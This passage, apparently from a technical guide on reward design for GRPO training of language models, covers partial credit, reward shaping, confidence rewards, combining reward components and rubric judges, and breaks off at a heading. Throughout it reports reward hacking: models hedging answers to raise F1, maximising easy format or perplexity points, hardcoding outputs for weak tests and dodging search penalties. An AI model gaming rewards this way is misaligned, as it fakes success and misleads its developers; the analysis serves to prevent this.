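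More generally, if a success earns 1 and a near miss earns c, a policy that always nearly succeeds earns c on average. A policy that succeeds with probability p and otherwise earns nothing averages p, so it scores lower whenever c is greater than p. For a weak model, even a small c can exceed p. If the ticket model succeeds 2% of the time, any credit above 0.02 makes a reliable near miss worth more than its occasional successes.

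F1 has the same problem when the model is unsure. If the answer to a question is equally likely to be "Paris" or "Lyon", picking one earns 0.50 on average. Writing "Paris Lyon" earns 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67 every time, even though it never matches the reference exactly. This hedging may partly explain why the F1 agent's answers in Xu and colleagues' experiment were about 18% longer than the exact-match agent's.

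Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, measured the effect of partial credit on a model that grades other models' responses. They trained Qwen3-4B to grade each of two responses from 1 to 5, with a reward of 1 for every grade that matched the human one. Adding half credit for a grade that was off by one barely changed the model's accuracy on individual grades (a score of 37.3 instead of 37.1). However, the share of pairs in which its grades ranked the two responses as people did, including ties, fell from 58.3% to 51.5%.

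A plausible reason is that half credit favors middle grades. Suppose the model thinks a response deserves a 3 with probability 40%, a 4 with probability 20% and a 5 with probability 40%. When only exact grades count, it should answer 3 or 5, for an expected reward of 0.40. With half credit, it should answer 4, for an expected reward of 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a 3 or a 5. If it gives both responses in a pair a 4, they tie. The researchers got their best grading score, 39.4, by combining half credit with a bonus for ranking the two responses correctly, and agreement on the better response then rose to 60.0%.

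### Tiny differences become large advantages

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies even trivial differences. Suppose a judge gives seven ticket summaries 0.70 and an eighth 0.71. The group mean is 0.70125 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the eighth summary gets an advantage of 0.00875 / 0.0033 = +2.65 and the others get −0.38. These are the same advantages as for one complete success and seven complete failures.

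If the extra 0.01 is noise in the judge's scores, the model gets a full-sized update in a random direction. These errors mostly cancel over many groups, but a consistent bias doesn't. If the judge tends to give longer summaries an extra 0.01, then in groups that would otherwise be tied, the update favours length as strongly as it would favour a correct category in other groups.

The division also makes it less effective to fix reversed rankings by giving near misses very little credit. In a group with no complete successes, where every rollout scores either 0 or c, the advantages are the same whether c is 0.67 or 0.01. Removing the division, as Dr. GRPO does, keeps the advantages small when the score differences are small. The scores can also be rounded before computing advantages. Rounding to the nearest tenth would reduce every advantage in the group of summaries to zero, which is better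 than learning from noise.

### Points that are easy to collect

Some parts of a graded score are usually easier to raise than others. If 70% of the company's emails are of normal urgency, a model can get a third of the credit on those emails by always writing "normal". In programming, a model can pass weak tests without solving the problem, for example by returning the expected outputs for the tested inputs.

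The average reward may not show this. The F1 reward of Verma's search agent stayed at about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. He advises that every increase in reward should require the model to get closer to a correct answer. By the same rule, he recommends credit for intermediate steps in mathematics only where a program can check each step independently. Otherwise the model can produce steps just to earn points.

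### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Researchers studied this problem long before language models. Reward shaping means adding a reward F to the task reward R to guide learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes training the agent on R + F but measuring its performance by R alone. In a well-known 1998 failure, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

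Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which an agent can earn more from partial credit than from reaching the goal. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move toward the goal earns an extra 3, moving forward and back again yields (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. The agent can repeat this forever and eventually earn more than 100. The solution is to subtract 3 when the agent moves away from the goal, so that moving forward and back yields −2, just as it did without the extra reward.

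Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can represent how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra reward is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole episode add up to:

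(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state always has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping then shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

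For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the final state is the finished response. Giving a finished ticket partial credit of 2/3 amounts to giving its final state a potential of 2/3. Another ticket's final state might have a potential of 1/3, so the extra reward depends on the response and the guarantee no longer holds. Both *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) stress that the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end. Applying this rule to the tickets would cancel all the partial credit at the last token.

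In ordinary GRPO, which uses one total score per rollout, shaping that satisfies the theorem would therefore have no effect. It would add the same constant to every rollout for an email, and subtracting the group mean would remove it, so a silent group would stay silent. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* similarly observes that when only reaching a goal earns reward and final potentials are zero, all attempts that miss the goal have the same total. Its method keeps nonzero final potentials, giving up the guarantee in return for faster learning. Partial credit in GRPO makes the same trade, because the differences in total score that let silent groups contribute to training also put it outside the theorem.

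The best policy can stay the same even without the guarantee. If the ticket model can learn to get all three fields right on every email, that policy still earns the maximum average reward of 1. But if the model can't learn to do this, the best policy may change, because it then depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies, such as one that always gets two fields right and one that gets all three right 40% of the time.

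### Four rewards for the same mathematics problems

Sahoo compared binary, continuous and mixed rewards. Each run trained a small add-on to Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on GSM8K word problems, with one problem per step and four rollouts per problem. The model had already learned the response format through supervised fine-tuning, and the runs differed only in the reward.

The binary reward gave 1 for an exactly correct answer. It also gave 0.2 for using the required tags, with the total capped at 1, so a tidy wrong answer scored 0.2 and the reward wasn't strictly binary. The continuous reward was a weighted sum of four parts:

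- Correctness measured how close the number was to the right answer, including whether it was within a factor of ten.
- Perplexity measured how predictable the text was to a language model, with more predictable text scoring higher.
- Reasoning quality depended on the length of the reasoning and on the presence of step words and mathematical symbols.
- Consistency measured whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed.

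Each of the two mixed rewards used one of these designs alone for the first 50 steps, shifted the weight linearly to the second design between steps 50 and 150, and used the second alone for the last 50 steps.

| Reward | Test accuracy | Average reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40% | 0.287 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.589 |
| Continuous, then binary | 33% | 0.588 |
| Binary, then continuous | 33% | 0.589 |

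The continuous reward was about twice as high on average as the binary one, but the model trained on it solved fewer problems. Sahoo reports that the model quickly maximised easier components such as perplexity but struggled to improve correctness. Sahoo also notes that a model can earn reasoning points by inserting words like "first" and "second" without any real logic. The evidence for gaming is mixed, however, because perplexity at the end of training was slightly worse with the continuous reward (2.28) than with the binary one (2.18).

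The accuracy gap is also less certain than it looks. The test had 100 problems, so the standard error of the difference between 40% and 28% is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 100) = 0.066

The 12-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The 33% for the mixed rewards is within about one standard error of both other results. These calculations account only for chance in which problems were in the test. Sahoo ran each design with a single random seed, and training runs can vary widely between seeds. In Nie and colleagues' experiments on harder problems, three runs of the same method differed by as much as 22 points.

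The low scores in Sahoo's experiment are another reason for caution. Verma measured 81.7% on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B before any reinforcement learning, and about 94% after 100 steps with groups of eight. Differences in the model version, the response length or the way the software extracted answers may explain much of the gap. If so, the four rewards may have differed partly in how well they taught the model to cope with the test conditions.

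According to the paper's abstract, mixed rewards lead to faster convergence and more stable training than either pure design, but the results don't support this. The run that switched from continuous to binary rewards had the lowest stability score of the four, 0.755, compared with 0.862 for binary and 0.911 for continuous. The score is also just 1 / (1 + reward variance), so a reward with a narrow range gets a high score whether or not the model is learning.

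The experiment doesn't isolate partial credit either, because the continuous reward combined it with perplexity, length and consistency. Partial credit is also less necessary for a model that solves around 40% of problems, since many of its groups already contain both right and wrong answers. The experiment shows at most that a richer score isn't automatically better, even over a short run.

### Rewarding honest confidence

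Binary rewards give models a reason to guess whenever they have any chance of being right. If a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being correct, guessing earns an average reward of 0.10, while "I don't know" earns 0. The model also loses nothing by sounding certain, because its stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this with a continuous reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is:

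R = a − (q − a)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging probability forecasts. A right answer with confidence 0.9 scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence scores −0.81. A wrong answer with confidence 0.2 scores −0.04.

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

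In the last form, only −(q − p)² depends on the stated confidence. It is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model also has an incentive to choose that answer. In the 10% case, claiming 90% confidence has an expected reward of 0.01 − 0.64 = −0.63, while claiming 10% has an expected reward of 0.01. The model still gains slightly by guessing, but it now has a reason to report that its confidence is low.

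Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. If the logarithmic score, another standard measure that favours honest forecasts, replaced the Brier score, it could outweigh correctness because it has no lower limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest confidence of 0.5 would then have an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

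This reward avoids the main weakness of partial credit because wrong answers score at most 0 and right answers at least 0. It can also provide a training signal in groups that would otherwise have none because every answer earned the same reward. If all eight answers to a question are wrong but are given with different confidences, their rewards differ, although the model learns from them how confident to be rather than what the answer is.

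The average reward still doesn't rank policies purely by accuracy. A policy that is always right on 40% of emails and always wrong on the rest, and reports 100% confidence on the first group and 0% on the second, averages 0.40. A policy that has a 60% chance of being right on every email and reports 60% confidence averages 0.6² = 0.36, although it is more accurate. This ranking may be reasonable for the support tickets, because the company could send the low-confidence emails to a human agent.

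Damani and colleagues tested the reward by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. With a binary reward, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37. With the Brier term, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% instead of 63.0%). When the researchers gave the binary-reward model the same instructions to analyse its confidence as the Brier model, the gap only fell to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instructions.

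The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks. On six datasets not used in training, the average gap was 0.40 for the untrained model, 0.46 after training with the binary reward, and 0.21 after training with the Brier term. The model trained with the Brier term was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

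## Combining several rewards: sums, weights and gates

A usable support ticket needs valid JSON and the right category and urgency, so the company could score format and content separately and combine the two scores into one reward. This multi-component reward can distinguish a validly formatted ticket with the wrong category from a correct answer written in prose. What the model learns depends on the rule that combines the scores and on how GRPO transforms the combined reward.

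### The same four tickets under six rules

Let F be 1 if the JSON is valid and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the category and urgency are right and 0 otherwise. The common ways to combine them are:

- Plain sum: F + C.
- Weighted sum, here with most of the weight on content: 0.2F + 0.8C.
- Product: F × C.
- Gate, which pays one component only if another has reached a threshold. Format can depend on content (C + C × F), or content on format (F + F × C).
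- Penalty: C − 2(1 − F), which takes away 2 points for invalid JSON.

| | Sum | Weighted sum | Product | Format pays only if content is right | Content pays only if JSON is valid | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right content, valid JSON | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Right content, invalid JSON | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong content, valid JSON | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong content, invalid JSON | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
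| Silent groups of eight at the start | 1.2% | 1.2% | 85% | 1.7% | 66% | 1.2% |

The last row assumes the running example's starting rates of 5% valid JSON and 40% correct content. The product is the same all-or-nothing reward as before, so 85% of its groups are again silent.

The penalty is equivalent to a weighted sum in which format counts twice as much as content. With the penalty, the reward is C + 2F − 2, and GRPO removes the constant −2 when it subtracts the group mean. *FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of this size on a 32-billion-parameter model for financial questions. The model lost 2 points if it didn't put its reasoning between the required tags and its answer in a box.

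Some of these rules require a model judge, because a program can read the category only from valid JSON and so can't score the content of a prose answer. If the company uses only a program, the content reward automatically depends on the format. The reward then has a gate even if no one intended one, and 66% of groups are silent.

### Payment for format alone

If the rewards are simply added, a valid ticket in the wrong category earns half of the maximum. On emails that the model can't categorise, the average reward could rise from 0.05 to 1.00 without the model producing any usable tickets. Verma says that a format reward of 1.0 with zero accuracy is among the problems people report most often in online forums. His remedy is to multiply the rewards instead, so that good format earns nothing unless the answer is also right.

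The gate stops the total reward from rising while accuracy stays at zero, but it wouldn't have fixed those runs. If the model never gets an answer right, every rollout scores 0 under the gate and the model learns nothing, not even the format. The format reward didn't cause the zero accuracy in those runs. It does harm when the model can raise its format score by making the content worse, or when a developer trusts the total and lets a failing run continue.

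When a model sometimes gets the content right, the gate weakens its incentive to produce valid JSON but doesn't remove it. Under the plain sum, valid JSON adds 1 point to the reward on every email. With the gate, it adds that point only when the content is also right, which happens on 40% of emails, so it adds 0.4 points on average.

A small separate reward can also fail in the opposite way, when the model learns to go without it. *R3S* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in the language of the question. One baseline gave 1 for a right answer and a separate 0.1 for reasoning in that language. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model this worked in French, but on Korean problems the model got 38.9% right, essentially none of them while reasoning in Korean. The best method in the study solved 26.2% while reasoning in Korean. At that rate,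 reasoning in Korean would earn 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36 on average, less than the 0.39 the model earned without it. This can't be the full explanation, because similar arithmetic also favours switching away from Thai, yet the model did reason in Thai on Thai problems. The paper's own method gave 1 for a correct and valid response, 0.1 for a wrong but valid one and 0 for anything else, so a right answer in the wrong language earned nothing. It also changed the training problems and added hints, so its better results are only partly due to the reward rule.

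Rewards with many parts often combine addition with gates. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding reward with seven parts and a maximum of 1.50. A program that runs but fails a test receives 0.40 for format, syntax, compilation and running, and up to 0.30 more for resembling the reference solution. A program can receive up to 0.20 for speed only if it passes every test, since otherwise the model could earn this reward with a fast program that does nothing.

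### A search agent with a five-part reward

Verma's search agent shows what can happen when a sum pays for good habits regardless of the result. Its reward was:

F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

F1 measured word overlap with the correct answer. Grounding measured how much of the answer's wording appeared in the passages the agent had retrieved. The three penalties were for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. An agent could give a wrong answer, copy its wording from a retrieved passage, search only once and still collect nearly all the points for behaviour.

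By step 1,000, about 88% of answers were grounded, but exact-match accuracy had fallen to the 19.9% reported earlier. The run collapsed at step 1,302, with responses running into the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which convinced him that the reward was at fault. He writes that the agent had learned to search a lot in order to look diligent, but his log shows about one query per question at step 1,000, which looks more like an agent avoiding the search penalties.

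Changing the weights would have moved the problem elsewhere, so he changed the form:

reward = F1 + g(F1) × (w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions)

Here g(x) = x / (1 + e^−x). The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1, so behaviour counts more as the answer gets better.

Verma prefers this smooth gate to an on-off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't require that, since it uses only the reward's value and takes derivatives only of the policy's token probabilities. His other reason is sound. A partly right answer with good grounding scores a little more than a partly right guess, so more groups contain reward differences to learn from. As a side effect, the gate switches off the penalties along with the grounding reward, so an agent that gets a question completely wrong receives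 the same reward whether it searched once or twenty times.

The gate helped, though it is hard to say by how much. In Verma's comparison runs, the five-part reward without the gate did worse but did not collapse, and a gate with a constant weight did worst among the runs that kept the extra components. With F1 alone, the agent searched far too much and collapsed by about step 600. Xu and colleagues' F1 agent also collapsed until they added two small penalties. Verma's explanation is that the scores for several components rarely all stop differing within groups at the same time, so some signal remains when F1 provides none.

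He hasn't established which components matter. The run without grounding ran out of memory at step 618. He paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250 and hadn't yet started the one without the redundancy penalty. Two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he hasn't explained the difference.

Gating also requires some correct answers. If correctness is near zero on almost every rollout, Verma recommends applying the usual remedies for an all-zero reward before adding a gate.

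A gate can depend on something other than correctness, such as length. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple trained models to caption images, and rewarded fluent language only if the caption's length fell between a lower and an upper multiple of a reference caption's length. They chose this over a penalty proportional to the difference in length because the penalty would have pulled every caption towards the reference length early in training and limited what the model tried.

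### What GRPO does to a sum

Even a sensible sum goes through GRPO's normalisation before it affects the model. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, illustrate the effect with two rollouts and two binary rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71, although the better rollout now satisfies both requirements instead of one. (The convention used for the tickets would give −1 and +1 in both cases.)

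In larger groups, the sum also doesn't show which requirement a rollout met. Suppose that, of eight tickets from the starting model, one is valid JSON with the wrong category, three are right answers in prose and four are wrong answers in prose. The first four each total one and the other four total zero, so the first four all get an advantage of +1.00 and the others −1.00, regardless of whether the reward came from format or content. Ye and colleagues prove more generally that, with the other rollouts held fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on its total, even when rewards are continuous.

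However, the components don't contribute equally to the ranking of totals. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO in effect weights each component by its standard deviation within the group. If a judge's score for the summary ranges over 10 points while the JSON check gives 0 or 1, the judge's score determines most of the ranking, regardless of how important the designer considers each component. The component with the larger spread also contributes most to the standard deviation of the total, which GRPO divides by. In a three-reward example from Hu and colleagues, the variance of one reward makes up 91% of the variance of the total.

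### Normalising each reward before adding

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, changes the order of the two steps. It computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group and then adds them, with weights if desired:

A_i = w₁ × (r₁ᵢ − mean of r₁) / (std of r₁) + w₂ × (r₂ᵢ − mean of r₂) / (std of r₂) + …

A last step rescales the results across the batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the two-rollout case, if one rollout meets both requirements and the other meets neither, the first now gets +1.41. If it meets just one more requirement than the other, it still gets +0.71.

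The paper's three-rollout example is less convincing. Suppose the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO gives zero advantages. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here and so preserve the difference. The separate advantages are indeed non-zero:

first reward: (0.58, 0.58, −1.15)

second reward: (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15)

But with equal weights they add up to (0, 0, 0), so the group gives no learning signal under GDPO either. The same happens in a group of any size when two equally weighted binary rewards always total 1, because one reward's normalized values are then the negatives of the other's. Unequal weights would produce a signal, but they would also do so in ordinary GRPO.

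In groups of two or three, all binary rewards that vary within the group have the same standard deviation. GDPO with equal weights then multiplies the centred total by a constant, so it matches GRPO without the standard-deviation division, apart from the final rescaling. The methods differ more in larger groups or when the rewards have different ranges.

In the group of eight tickets, only one is valid JSON, so it gets +2.65 for format. It gets −0.77 for its wrong category, for a total of +1.87. Each right answer in prose gets +1.29 for content and −0.38 for format, for a total of +0.91. GDPO therefore pushes about twice as hard towards the valid ticket as towards each correct answer, because valid JSON is rarer in this group. This probably helps the ticket model at the start, but the same arithmetic would favour any other rare feature that earned a reward, even an unimportant one.

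### GDPO on tool calls

Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model has to name the right software function and fill in its parameters. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four rollouts per question, repeated each setting five times and tested on a public benchmark of function calls:

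| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's lead over GRPO is consistent but modest. The 0% format score is more striking, because that model got worse at format during training while learning to make better calls. The researchers describe this as instability, but the ranges of the two rewards suggest a more specific cause. Perfect format was worth 1 point and the correctness score spanned 6, so format had a much smaller effect on the total. When all the calls in a group were equally good, ordinary GRPO would still have enlarged a difference in format to a full-sized advantage by dividing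 by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, the advantage stayed small. If this is right, rescaling the correctness reward to run from 0 to 1 might have prevented much of the failure, but the researchers don't report such a run.

### An easy reward beside a hard one

The mathematics experiments added a length reward that competes with correctness. A response earned 1 for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The limit was severe, since a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model exceeded it on 85.6% of its attempts at AIME problems before training.

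In the paper's training curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO, and under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. The model scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 23.1% after training with GRPO, and 29.4% after training with GDPO.

Halving the weight of the length reward hardly loosened the length limit for the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers kept the weight of correctness at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At those weights, the share of overlong AIME answers was 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9% under GRPO, and 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9% under GDPO.

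Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since the model maximises the easier reward first, whatever its weight. Normalisation in GRPO adds to the problem. When every answer in the group is wrong, a small reward for length counts as much as a large one, as with partial credit for near misses. Any positive weight on length also favours shortening an answer wherever the model can do so without making it wrong.

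A gate worked better. The researchers paid for length only when the answer was right, so a short wrong answer earned nothing:

| Length reward | Method | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| Always paid | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| Always paid | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% |
| Paid only if right | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
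| Paid only if right | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% |

With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the level before training, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This increase is plausible because the gated reward is 0 whenever all the answers to a problem are wrong, so the model gains nothing by being brief on the problems it finds hardest. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 points is between one and two problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each. The gain of 1.6 points across all five benchmarks is probably a better measure of the gate's effect on accuracy.

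The weights also became more useful with the gate in place. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of overlong AIME answers from 12.3% to 32.8% under GDPO and from 29.2% to 51.2% under GRPO. The gate and the lower weight together brought GRPO's average accuracy over the five benchmarks close to GDPO's (70.6% compared with 71.2%), though GRPO produced more overlong answers (20.2% on average compared with 13.8%).

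The coding experiments suggest that adding a reward can make a model worse at what the other rewards measure. With two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for length if all tests passed, the average pass rate over four benchmarks was 63.4% for GDPO and 60.9% for GRPO. Adding a third reward, for code that runs without errors, reduced the share of programs with errors from 19.6% to 12.8% under GDPO and from 21.0% to 14.2% under GRPO. But GDPO's pass rate also fell, to 62.0%, nearly equal to GRPO's 61.9%. This may be because each separately normalised reward has the same influence by default, so a third reward reduces the influence of the other two.

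### Other tests of GDPO

Results from other groups are mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports the cleanest comparison in GDPO's favour. Its experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards that don't need reference answers, including one for the model's own certainty, and varied only the order of adding and normalising. Accuracy held its peak through training when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and then drifted down when they were added first. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO improved accuracy on questions about images by 2% on average.

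Hu and colleagues found a smaller difference between GDPO and GRPO with their seven-part coding reward. Averaged over four benchmarks, the two methods were within 0.2 points at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. Their method beat both at every size. It keeps the ordinary sum of the rewards and divides it by a number based on the correlations between them instead of their variances, which changes how much each group counts but not how its rollouts rank.

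Verma normalised the five reward components of his search agent separately in four versions of a method, and none matched the gated sum. He calls the method GDPO, short for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's GDPO. The first version failed, the second was unstable and crashed, the third ran out of memory at about step 213 without having learned anything, and he stopped the fourth at about step 250 because it had not learned anything either.

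Verma argues that the components were correlated, so their separate advantages partly cancelled. Positive correlation alone wouldn't cause this, because rewards that rise together reinforce each other when added. The conflict more likely came from the penalties. An agent that searches more finds better support for its answer but incurs a larger penalty, and separate normalisation would make the search penalty as influential as correctness unless the weights compensated. Since one version crashed and another ran out of memory, the four runs are weaker evidence against the method than Verma suggests. They do show that anyone using the method still has to decide which component matters most.

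### Conflicts between components

Several 2026 papers keep separate normalisation but criticise the step that follows it. *GD²PO* (2026) drops rollouts whose component advantages strongly conflict, and gives less weight to prompts with few remaining rollouts. In the group of eight tickets, a strict version of this filter would do harm by leaving only the four complete failures, because the lone valid ticket and the three right answers in prose each have one positive and one negative advantage.

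*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents that act as caregivers, objects that GDPO treats safety as just one of five normalised rewards. Good scores on the other four can make up for an unsafe action. A larger weight on safety would increase the penalty for such an action, while a gate would withhold all the other rewards for it.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, note that GDPO still gives every token in a response the same total advantage, although each check concerns only a few tokens. Their method has the model reread its response with and without the information that a check uses, and measures how much its next-token probabilities change at each position. Positions where these change most get most of that reward's advantage. For a ticket, the advantage for content should then fall mainly on the words "billing" and "high",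 and the advantage for format on the brackets and quotation marks. They report faster learning and better results than the methods they compared it with on database queries, instructions with several constraints, and tool calls.

A designer can also add a component after normalisation. *ExTra* (2026) computes the usual advantage from correctness, then adds a bonus for correct solutions that differ from the others in the group. Adding the bonus to the reward before normalisation would change the group's standard deviation and so alter the advantages for correctness. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues against combining rewards into one number at all, because the result is sensitive to the scale of each reward and the updates from different rewards can interfere with each other.

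### What a weight means

Whether GRPO's treatment of sums is a flaw depends on what the designer means by the weights. If valid JSON and right content are worth one point each, two tickets with one point each are equally good, and GRPO is right to give them the same advantage. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) formalize this distinction in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. Summing the rewards before normalizing applies the chosen weights to the raw rewards. GDPO follows a different objective, in which each reward's weight on a given prompt is the chosen weight divided by that reward's standard deviation on that prompt. A reward with a small but nonzero standard deviation therefore counts for more. This suits a designer who wants rewards on incompatible scales to all have influence, but it is less suitable when the points already reflect what each component is worth.

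Weights are even harder to interpret when rewards are correlated, and gates make rewards correlated. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the rewards for format, length and structure were all zero unless accuracy was positive, so they rose and fell together. Adding correlated rewards counts their shared variation once for each reward. The researchers' method removes this overlap before adding the rewards. With three rewards, its training reward was higher than GDPO's in all seven seeds, by 3.8% on average, but its accuracy on held-out problems was slightly lower.

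Removing the overlap between rewards can reverse the sign of a weight. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a > b, the effective weight of the second reward becomes negative when their correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²). With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.3 for format, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics run, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, and the effective weights became 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. Correct answers without the required format then got a larger advantage than correct answers with it, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

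## Rewarding quality with rubrics and model judges

A program can check a ticket's JSON, category and urgency, but it can't tell whether the summary will help the support agent. Medical advice, explanations and most kinds of writing have the same problem. Developers usually have a judge model score such text, often against a rubric.

### From criteria to a number

Building a rubric reward takes four steps. The developer writes criteria that have a yes-or-no answer, gives each one a weight, and has the judge mark a response against each of them. The software then adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divides by the total weight:

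r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the company writes the rubric below and applies it to two summaries of the email about the double payment:

- Summary A: "Customer paid the March invoice twice and wants one payment back."
- Summary B: "Customer has an urgent request about a billing problem with an invoice."

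| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that the problem is about billing | 3 | yes | yes |
| Mentions the invoice | 2 | yes | yes |
| Shows that the customer wants something done | 2 | yes | yes |
| Conveys how urgent the matter is | 2 | no | yes |
| Is one sentence of at most 20 words | 1 | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Summary B gets full marks, but the agent would still have to open the email to find out what happened. If a group of eight contains B and seven summaries like A, B gets a large advantage because it is the only one scored as a success. Training then pushes the model towards useless summaries, even though the judge marked every criterion correctly.

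These criteria are too general, since they would fit almost any billing email. If the first becomes "Says that the customer paid the same invoice twice" and the third becomes "Says that the customer wants one payment back", A still scores 0.8 and B drops to 0.5. But the new criteria fit only this email, so the company would need different ones for every email in its training set.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing rewards by the total weight does not change the advantages in standard GRPO, because it rescales every reward in a group equally.

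### *Rubrics as Rewards*

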